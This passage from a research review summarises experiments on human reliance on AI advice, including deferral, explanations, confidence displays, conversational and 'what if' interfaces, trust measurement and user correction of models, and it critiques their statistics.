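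None of these experiments counted a late answer as a failure, so their accuracy figures overstate what users could achieve with a device that cannot wait, such as a car that asks its driver to take over.

### Software agents that ask

Software agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks such as repairing code, face a similar problem when their instructions are incomplete. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested whether such agents could detect missing information, ask for it and use the answers to do better. The models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, so they often lacked a sound basis for deciding when to ask, though newer models may do better. *Asking What Matters* (2026) treats it as established that clarifying questions help, and adds that a good question must be about something that affects the result and that the user is likely to know. For example, someone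 who reports a fault in a program may know what they clicked but not which file contains the error. The experiments used a simulated user, so they rest on the same kind of assumption as simulated deferral. Agents may also ask permission before a risky action, which requires the user to judge a plan rather than supply a missing fact. A high approval rate would not show that these requests protect anyone, because users may be approving sound plans or may have stopped reading them.

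## Experiments on showing users explanations and confidence

Most experiments on explanations require more of people than deferral does, because the AI suggests an answer to every case and a person who sees the suggestion makes every decision. To find out what an explanation contributes, researchers have to measure the performance of the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI's answer, and the person with both the answer and an explanation.

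### Why all four measurements are needed

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, studied all four in one experiment. They asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor's reply praised a pupil effectively, for example by mentioning the pupil's effort instead of just saying "good job". The language model GPT-4 judged the same replies, which the researchers chose so that it would be right about 80% of the time. Each participant judged 20 replies under each of five conditions. The table averages the tutors' results with everyone else's.

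| What participants saw | Right answers | Wrong answers where the AI was wrong | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 71% | 53% | 7 s |
| The AI's answer | 72% | 71% | 6 s |
| The answer and highlighted phrases | 73% | 72% | 12 s |
| The answer and written reasons | 74% | 77% | 11 s |
| The answer, highlights and reasons | 75% | 78% | 12 s |

The AI alone was right 80% of the time, so the participants made its results worse. Without that figure, the experiment would look like a success, because people were significantly more accurate with the AI than without it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies with the same problem. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

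Neither kind of explanation had a statistically significant effect on accuracy compared with showing the answer alone, and both made people much slower. The answer-only condition is just as important, because without it Chen and colleagues might have credited the explanations with the whole improvement over people working alone.

Participants who saw only the AI's answer were wrong on 71% of the replies that it got wrong, compared with a baseline of 53% when people worked alone. The AI can account for only the other 18 percentage points. Adding written reasons led to a further, statistically significant increase in overreliance, while highlighting had no significant effect.

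Training did not help the tutors, who were no more accurate than the other participants when working alone and less accurate overall, partly because they overrode more of the AI's correct answers. Schöning and Westerkamp assume that the user is the expert on the task. A manufacturer should test that assumption before relying on it.

### The average of 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) screened 5,126 papers for experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions and so produced more than one result.

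The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a common measure, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a slight correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 percentage points if the standard deviation is 10 points, but 2.5 points if the standard deviation is 5.

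On average, people did better with an AI than alone (augmentation, g = 0.64). But the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, so there was no synergy (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, people would score 6.4 points higher with the AI than alone, but 2.3 points lower than the better of the two alone.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, working together produced synergy (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, it produced a loss (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

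| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The figures fit this explanation. If the errors of the person and the AI were independent, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds, so each pair could have gained 14 or 15 points over its better member. The bird pair gained nine points and the hotel pair lost four, probably because people chose better between the AI's judgement and their own when identifying birds.

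Showing users the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference to synergy or augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and confidence.

That advice may go too far, because the average effect could be close to zero even if explanations help in some tasks and do harm in others. Almost 98% of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on the task, but they did not have enough experiments to detect this.

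The average is also weak evidence about a device that asks its user for help, because in more than 95% of the human-AI systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. These produced a small gain (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss or a large gain.

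### Explanations that convince people either way

Experiments that Bansal and colleagues ran several years ago show how explanations can fail to improve average performance. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that blindly following it would not be the best strategy. Participants also earned a bonus if they clearly outperformed the AI.

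One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as the words that had most influenced the answer. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when people saw only the answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. On all three tasks, people and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not significantly increase that gain on any of them.

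Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, people became more accurate where the AI was right and less accurate where it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations helped people correct the AI. Most of its errors there were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have noticed the errors and become more careful.

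Bansal and colleagues tested two ways to improve the explanations. In the first, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand. Among participants judging beer reviews, 70% of those shown these phrases called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those shown only the AI's confidence, but those shown the phrases were no more accurate. In the second, they highlighted evidence for both possible answers when the AI was less confident. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, as intended, but overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

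The AI's confidence was informative, since seven of its eight errors on the 50 beer reviews were in the less confident half. Suppose the AI had decided the more confident half itself and a person working alone had decided the rest. The AI would have got 24 of its 25 right, and a person with the usual 82% accuracy would have got 20.5 of the other 25 right, for a total of 89%. This equals the best result in the experiment, but the person would have read half as many reviews. People might be less accurate on the doubtful reviews, but the calculation suggests that a good confidence estimate may be more useful for choosing which reviews to ask people about than for showing to them.

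### Making a wrong answer easier to spot

According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), people check an AI's answer when doing so is worth the effort. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, they may skip it and accept the answer. This would explain why so many experiments found no benefit from explanations. On this account, explanations should help when they make checking much easier than doing the task.

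One experiment used mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time, and people working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

Among 340 participants, the drawn path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes (50-by-50) but not on small or medium ones. It also made people more accurate on the largest mazes, according to an exploratory analysis. A written version of the path ("left, up, right") did not reduce overreliance, because following it through the maze was tedious. In another experiment with 114 people, overreliance fell when the reward for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

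Overreliance therefore isn't inevitable, and these results support the verifiability thesis that Fok and Weld later proposed. But Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. Real explanations rarely guarantee this, as the experiments on hidden cues in heat maps showed. A user of a real device could find an explanation easy to check and still miss the error.

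In their most striking result, none of the 15 participants who saw the path turn blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer. This result has a similar problem, because a program that can detect where a path crosses a wall can also reject the answer without showing it to anyone. A device that can detect its errors this reliably should try again before it involves the user.

### What an explanation adds to the answer

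Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed people an AI's answer before its explanation to separate the effects of the two. They gave 27 students visual puzzles and asked them to work out the missing panel of each pattern. The students first answered alone, could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and could change it again after seeing a heat map or a written explanation.

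| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but did not raise their confidence. Their confidence rose when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. A user who judged the interface by how confident it made them would therefore credit the explanation for a gain in accuracy that came from the answer. The explanation did not help the students catch errors either, since on puzzles where the AI was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation.

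This experiment was small, and the students saw the explanation only after responding to the AI's answer. An explanation shown with the answer might have more influence. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested separate groups of 20 students on puzzles that the AI got right 60% of the time. Students without the AI got 24.6% right. The groups with the AI got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences between those who saw only its answer and those who also saw a heat map, a written explanation or the probability of each option.

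Accuracy was highest with the probabilities, at 60.5%, and students who saw them corrected 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for those who read written explanations. The differences between groups in correcting errors narrowly missed statistical significance. The comparison is also imperfect because the probabilities and the written explanations came from different models, which may have made different kinds of error.

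### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce fluent reasons for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations do more harm. The 320 participants used a short table of facts to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o gave a prediction for each case, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

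None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive version had no such effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off, but it slowed their decisions. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The neutral explanation increased agreement the most, so a manufacturer cannot prevent overreliance just by keeping the wording neutral.

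This agrees with an earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), as summarised in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). The meta-analysis found that people performed better with an AI's assistance, but that showing them explanations along with its predictions did not improve their performance further.

Cohen and colleagues found a clear exception. They gave 80 students ten LSAT questions, of which ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly, and divided them into four groups:

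| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's own explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and they were more accurate than the AI alone. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had written an argument for every option, including the wrong ones. Students may have learned more from the AI's explanations about where its reasoning failed, and they could compare those explanations directly with the wording of the question. Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit a verbal task better than a visual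 puzzle.

The result needs repeating before a manufacturer relies on it. Each group had only 20 students, and the paper reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting errors, which suggests a copying mistake. No group worked without the AI, so we can't tell whether the students would have done as well alone. People working alone got 67% right in a pilot test by Bansal and colleagues, but that test covered 20 LSAT questions, and Cohen and colleagues deliberately chose ten fairly hard ones.

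Displaying the probabilities did not help the students here, because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

### Splitting advice by data source

Many devices combine several kinds of data, such as camera images and distance readings. An interface could show the prediction based on each source, so that users can be more careful when the predictions differ. Mishra and colleagues tested this idea by having 240 people judge whether the asking price of each of 16 used cars was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed the photographs, the specifications, and both together. Its overall answer, which every participant saw, was right for 75% of the cars.

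| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall answer only | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Separate assessments as well | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Explanations increased accuracy by 2.1 points when people saw only the overall answer and by 3.8 points when they also saw the separate assessments. Mishra and colleagues call this an increase in appropriate reliance, but the explanations only helped people follow correct advice, which they did 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

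Showing people the separate assessments significantly reduced how often they overrode wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%. The whole decline came from cars on which the two assessments agreed, where the rate fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. People treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its assessments agreed. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

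If the same model interprets both a camera and a distance sensor, it may make the same mistake with each. The message "camera and distance sensor agree", meant to help users judge an alert, would then make the mistake more convincing. In a real device, agreement may also be a sign that the answer is right, so the manufacturer would need to measure how often the device is wrong when the two agree.

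Every group in this experiment was less accurate than the AI alone. Participants overrode its advice 30.5% of the time, and about two thirds of these overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The explanations could therefore raise accuracy by making people follow the AI more often, without helping anyone recognise its errors. For example, if the AI is right 75% of the time and a display makes people follow both its right and wrong answers 10 percentage points more often, they gain 7.5 points of accuracy and lose 2.5, a net gain of 5. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this reduces reliance loss but does not help people tell which answers to follow.

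### Explaining the cases a device is unsure about

The same increase in agreement improves accuracy much less if the device asks only about doubtful cases. The wildlife AI was right on 57.7% of the photographs it deferred. If an explanation made people follow its answers 10 percentage points more often, whether or not those answers were right, their accuracy would rise by only about 1.5 points. On yes-or-no questions where the AI is right less than half the time, their accuracy would fall, so an explanation that helps when users see every answer could reduce accuracy when they see only the hard cases.

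Schöning and Westerkamp's interface only has to describe the problem, though, and doesn't have to justify an answer. A robot vacuum could show its owner a photograph and ask what the object is, without adding that it is probably a cable because it is long and thin. In the wildlife experiment, people were most accurate when they knew the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. All the explanations described here accompanied an answer, so these experiments did not test whether a good description of the problem would help more.

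## Experiments and surveys on letting users question the system

A fixed explanation answers one question, which the designer chose in advance. Designers can instead let users ask their own questions in a dialogue, or give them "what if" controls that show how the output changes with the input. They can also keep the same explanation but have users form their own view before they see the AI's answer.

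In 2021, Liu, Lai and Tan published *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making*, an early test of "what if" controls, which let people change the facts of a case and see how the AI's prediction changed. In one task, people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. The controls made people rate the AI's help as more useful, but their decisions hardly improved.

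### Asking an AI about a loan

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a test of dialogue with explainable AI (XAI) at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Each of 306 people judged ten loan applications from eleven facts, such as income and credit history. They first decided alone. Then they saw the answer of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and they could change their decisions.

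One group saw only the AI's answer. The other four could also call up five kinds of explanation, including the facts that mattered most, the smallest change that would reverse the answer, and the AI's prediction for an altered application. They did so in different ways:

- on a dashboard with a tab for each explanation
- in a chat where they picked questions from a menu
- in the same chat with added prompts about the three facts they had relied on in their own first decision
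- in a chat where they typed questions freely to an assistant built on the language model GPT-4

| | Answer only | Dashboard | Menu chat | Menu chat with prompts | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Held firm when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
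| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time for the whole study | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

All four explanation interfaces made people follow the AI more and made them much worse at sticking with a right answer when the AI gave a wrong one. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group was less accurate than the AI alone.

He and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding or trust between conversation and the dashboard, although their summary says conversation can improve both. Participants with the dashboard or a menu chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its answer. For a more objective measure of understanding, the researchers compared the three facts each participant named as most important with the facts that had influenced the AI most. By this measure, people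 who used the GPT-4 chat understood the AI significantly less well than those with any other explanation interface. They also held firm significantly less often than people with the dashboard.

The GPT-4 result calls for some caution because the researchers had not included that group in their preregistered plan. The AI was also wrong about only three loans in ten, so each participant had few chances to resist a wrong recommendation. A newer language model might describe the explanations more accurately, but it might also be more persuasive.

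He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. In their data, people who reported more understanding and trust also relied on the AI more when it was wrong. Another possible mechanism, proposed by Lomo, Singh and Ray (2026) in *Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, is that natural-language dialogue makes a system seem more human and therefore unintentionally persuasive. The Delft results fit both explanations. Neither effect would matter much if the conversation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but a program can answer five kinds of question about a wrong prediction as readily as about a right one.

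### Trying out "what if"

"What if" controls let users test the AI themselves, without a conversation. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. In a training phase with five mushrooms, everyone saw a chart of how strongly each feature had influenced the AI's prediction. Half could also edit the features and see how the chart and the predicted probability changed.

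The editable chart had no significant effect on people's satisfaction with the explanations, their stated trust in the AI, or how often they later left a decision to it. However, participants did not have the chart in the test that followed, so the experiment tested whether five rounds of practice had a lasting effect, not whether the controls help people while they are using them to make a decision.

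A user who understands a device should be able to predict what it will do. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, tested this with 200 people and a program that judged whether sentences were positive or negative. Some participants were offered an interactive prediction interface. Those who used it predicted the program's behaviour no better than the others. Of those offered the interface, 21.3% never used it. The researchers counted them as non-users, so the comparison is not fully random, since more curious participants may have chosen to use the interface.

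They also made some versions of the program more random. People were worse at predicting these versions but felt just as able to. The users of the Delft chats were similarly poor judges of their own understanding. A driver who has asked a few "what if" questions may also feel able to predict the car and still be surprised by it.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they accept an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested versions in which people had to wait for the AI's answer, request it, or first commit to an answer of their own. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But participants liked them less, so a manufacturer that chose its interface by customer ratings would probably have rejected them.

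In a two-step workflow, people answer before they see the AI's answer. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a one-step workflow, in which the AI's answer is visible from the start. The 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the students. Half of the participants also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction.

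Spillner and colleagues report in their summary that they found no evidence that the two-step workflow reduces overreliance, but their detailed results show that people in the two-step groups followed wrong advice significantly more often, with or without explanations. Those participants were right 67% of the time before they saw the AI's answer. Final accuracy across the study was 73%, the same as the AI's.

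Spillner and colleagues think that people who had already put effort into a case may have become more open to advice about it, but the experiment did not test this. All participants saw the same 15 students, and the AI was wrong about only four, so the result depends heavily on those four cases. The researchers had to simulate the AI because real models were more than 95% accurate on this data, so the explanations could not have revealed a real model's weaknesses.

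The order of steps also changed how explanations affected trust. People who saw explanations reported more trust than people who did not when the workflow had two steps (3.34 against 3.20 on a five-point scale), but less when it had one (3.09 against 3.25). Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used a workflow with two or more steps. A driver-assistance system usually displays its warning immediately, so findings from those experiments may not apply to it.

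### Adapting the explanation to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave users different help depending on how much they trusted the AI at that moment, whereas the experiments above gave everyone the same interface throughout. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

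Doctors' trust in the AI affected how they used its next piece of advice. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore had the AI explain why its answer was right when trust was below 5, and why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. They report that this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Showing the same explanations every time helped less, and giving the doctors arguments for the AI's answer on every case made them less accurate.

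The effect on overall accuracy is smaller than these headline figures, because they cover only problems on which the user and the AI initially disagreed and the user's trust was unusually low or high. Suppose a user who is right 67% of the time and an AI that is right 71% of the time answer 1,000 two-option questions, and their errors are independent. They disagree on about 430. If trust is low in a fifth of those, a gain of 19 percentage points on that fifth adds about 16 right answers, which raises overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

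The two figures also largely reflect the same improvement. Srinivasan and Thomason measure inappropriate reliance by adding the rates of overreliance and underreliance (rejecting correct advice), so the total can reach 200%. If the AI is right in half of the disagreements, a 38-point fall in that total raises accuracy by 19 points, and 19% is the largest accuracy gain they report for low trust.

Each condition had only 20 to 30 participants. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, but the explanations may have changed which people developed low or high trust, so the low-trust cases in one condition may come from different kinds of people than those in another.

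The method would be hard to build into a device. Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately infer trust from people's behavior, so the device would have to keep asking users how much they trust it. Their participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, which gave them something to base their trust on. The owner of a robot vacuum, by contrast, may never find out whether an object the vacuum avoided was a cable.

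Even without an explanation, users with high trust in the AI relied less on wrong advice when they had to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer. For users with low trust, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help. A pause takes almost no memory or computation, so it would suit a small chip, but only in a device whose user can wait ten seconds.

### Why the results differ

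Deciding before seeing the AI's advice is not enough to protect people from wrong advice. Everyone in the Delft experiment decided first, but those using the menu chat still gave up a right answer about three times in four when the AI contradicted it. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants also decided first in every condition, so their improvements came from what happened afterwards.

Motivation may explain part of the difference. Srinivasan and Thomason paid a bonus for each right answer, while Spillner and colleagues paid everyone the same and gave no feedback until the end. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment had already shown that people rely less on an AI's wrong answers when they earn more for being right. Expertise may also matter. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often when they gave their own reading first.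 Radiologists have a trained judgement to defend, whereas people guessing which students will drop out may welcome a second opinion. However, participants' ratings of their own knowledge made no significant difference to overreliance in the student experiment.

The systems also gave different kinds of help. The adaptive system gave trusting users reasons to doubt the AI's answer, while most of the Delft explanations described how the AI had reached its answer. The prompts added to one of the menu chats only asked people to compare their own reasons with the AI's. If people mainly need a reason to reconsider the answer, a well-timed counter-argument may help more than five explanations on request.

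Finally, researchers count overreliance in different ways. Suppose a robot wrongly reports that there is no cable on the floor, and its owner had already thought the same. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes three ways to score the owner's final answer:

| Way of counting | How it scores this case |
|---|---|
| Traditional: did the person end up following wrong advice? | Overreliance |
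| Appropriateness: what did the person do after disagreeing with the AI? | Not counted, because they agreed from the start |
| Dominance: did the AI's influence help or harm the decision? | Harmful reliance |

Spillner and colleagues measured overreliance with the traditional count, which includes mistakes people would have made anyway. Srinivasan and Thomason counted only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the system. Their method can't be used in a one-step workflow, which has no record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Because the counts differ, two experiments can report different changes in overreliance even if their participants behaved identically.

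### What users say and what they do

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports the most favorable result for interactive explanations. Participants judged loans with an AI that was about 90% accurate and one that was about 65% accurate. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a list of important facts, 3.87 with a more detailed explanation, and 4.22 when participants could query the AI and explore what would have changed its answer. Sunny also reports that people accepted even the less accurate AI more readily if they could understand or challenge its reasoning.

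If that finding is right, it is a warning, because letting users ask questions did not make the worse AI more accurate. But the evidence is weak. The study spread 15 participants over four kinds of explanation, so each average came from about four people. Sunny gives no figures for the greater acceptance of the less accurate AI and measured trust only by questionnaire.

Larger experiments show that questionnaires reveal little about behaviour. In the student experiment, the correlation between people's reported trust and how often they agreed with the AI was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in reported trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in agreement. After allowing for other factors, Schuff and colleagues found that people who trusted the program more were worse at predicting what it would do.

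Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching to the AI's answer, which seems to contradict this. But they sorted all the decisions by trust level and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the differences between individuals and makes a correlation look much stronger. They also asked about trust just before each decision, while Spillner and colleagues asked once at the end. A manufacturer could use such ratings to predict how a large group of users will behave on average, but they are much less useful for predicting what any one user will do.

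In the mushroom experiment, Abbaspour Onari and colleagues measured what they call demonstrated trust, the share of decisions that a person hands to the AI without seeing its answer. In the test, participants chose whether to classify each of 20 new mushrooms themselves or delegate it to the AI. They kept 65% of the decisions, although 88.8% of participants said they knew little or nothing about mushrooms. They got 44.8% of these decisions wrong, while the AI got about 20% of the delegated ones wrong. Overall, about 36% of the decisions were wrong, compared with the roughly 20% that would have been wrong if participants had delegated everything.

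This lowered some participants' scores. In the high-risk group, a right answer earned 15 points and a wrong one lost 25. At those error rates, deciding alone lost about 3 points per mushroom on average, while delegating gained about 7. After the test, most participants nevertheless said they tended to trust the AI.

Some participants may have refused to delegate because they wanted to try for themselves, not because they distrusted the AI. Delegating without seeing an answer also takes more trust than following advice on a screen. This may be why people here used the AI too little, while people in the Delft experiment followed it too much. The same driver could sensibly be cautious about switching on automatic steering and then pay too little attention once it is on.

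*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* concludes that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. The behavioural evidence is also limited, because 20 of the 22 experiments used novices and seven used a simulated AI. The review lists cognitive forcing among the methods with a positive record of improving reliance, but the student experiment now complicates that record.

### What surveys can establish

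People say they want explanations and control. Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 179 students on online degree programmes about systems that use personal data to make recommendations. The students rated 12 statements about what was important to them from 1 ("does not apply") to 5 ("completely applies"). The statement "that I can ask follow-up questions" had a median of 4, so at least half of those who rated it chose 4 or 5. Receiving explanations of which criteria had led to a result had the highest median, 5, and the result matching the student's view of themselves had the lowest, 3.

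The statement about follow-up questions gave the example of an automated chat that can connect the user to a human if necessary, so a student who wanted only the human could have agreed with it as strongly as one who wanted the chatbot. The students were also rating features in general, because the study dashboard that prompted the survey did not exist yet. Drzyzga presented the results in 2023, when many respondents would have had little experience of chatting with an AI.

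A survey like this can show what a particular group says it values, and a representative sample could show how many drivers or patients share those preferences, but a survey cannot show whether people would use the feature or decide better with it. Respondents also answered about each feature separately, so they never had to give up one to get another. In the Delft experiment, the chats added 23 to 40 minutes to a study with ten decisions. To find out whether customers want a device they can question, a manufacturer would have to ask how much delay they would accept in return.

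## Experiments in which users correct the model

In the experiments described so far, users could change a decision but not the model behind it. Schöning and Westerkamp also want users to teach the AI, which could make a device more reliable even on cases that nobody checks. Experiments on this usually follow a cycle in which the model makes a prediction and gives a reason, the user corrects either one, and the software updates the model.

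### Explanatory debugging

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested an early version of this cycle with an email program called EluciDebug. It sorted messages into hockey and baseball by the words they contained and showed the words behind each choice, with stronger evidence in larger type. Users could label messages themselves, add words to the program's list, remove words from it, or drag a bar to make a word count more towards one of the sports.

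EluciDebug estimates how likely each word is in each folder:

probability of a word = (occurrences of the word + its starting count) / (occurrences of all listed words + all starting counts)

The starting count is normally 1, which keeps an unseen word from having a probability of zero. The user changes this count by dragging the bar. Suppose the ten listed words occur 90 times in the hockey folder, and "ice" accounts for 4 of these. Its probability is 5 in 100, or 5%. If the user raises its starting count to 6, the probability becomes 10 in 105, or 9.5%, as if five more messages had mentioned ice. New messages would gradually weaken this adjustment, so EluciDebug rescales it to keep its relative weight.

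In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. The program started with only ten labelled messages. One group used the full program, and the other used a version that gave no explanations and only let them label messages. The table gives averages. Accuracy is measured as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when messages are wrongly put in a folder and when messages that belong there are left out.

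| | Labels only | Labels, word changes and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Changes to words | None | 61 |
| F1 with the program's word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Changing words worked better than only labelling messages when the program used a short list of words. But when Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the labels-only group did better, because it had labelled almost four times as many messages. For the same number of corrections, that group never did better. Correcting the model's reasons therefore seems most useful when the model is small and labelled examples are scarce, which is often true of a device in a single home.

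The group with the full program also scored 52% higher on a test of how well they understood it. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because only that group had a chart of important words to consult during the test.

### Telling a model that its reason is wrong

EluciDebug used a simple model whose parts have readable names. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) extended the idea to other models and called it explanatory interactive learning. The software picks a case the model could learn from and shows the user the model's prediction and explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right for a wrong reason, another label would not help, so the user marks the part of the explanation that should not matter.

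The software can turn this mark into altered training examples. Suppose a robot vacuum correctly recognises a cable, but partly because the floor is wooden, as in most of its training photographs of cables. The owner marks the floor as irrelevant. The software makes copies of the photograph with other floors, labels them all "cable", and trains the model on them, so the model can no longer fit all the examples by relying on the floor. If the software makes three copies for each marked feature, marking two features produces six new examples.

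Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, also used a penalty, which they adapted from earlier work by Ross and colleagues. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. For one picture, their loss is:

loss = −c log p + λ₁ Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

In the first term, p is the probability the network gives to the correct class and c is a weight that compensates for rare classes, so the term falls as p rises. In the second, g measures how strongly the network's output reacts to a small change in one part of its internal representation, and A is 1 if the user marked that part as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The last term penalizes large parameters θ. The developers choose λ₁ and λ₂, which set the strength of each penalty.

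In a simplified version of the cable example, the robot adds 2 points for a thin shape and 3 points for a wooden floor, and g is the number of points each feature adds. If λ₁ is 0.1, the marked floor adds 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 to the loss. Reducing the floor's weight to 1 point cuts this to 0.1, so training will reduce the weight unless the floor improves the answers enough to offset the penalty. The thin shape incurs no penalty because the owner did not mark it.

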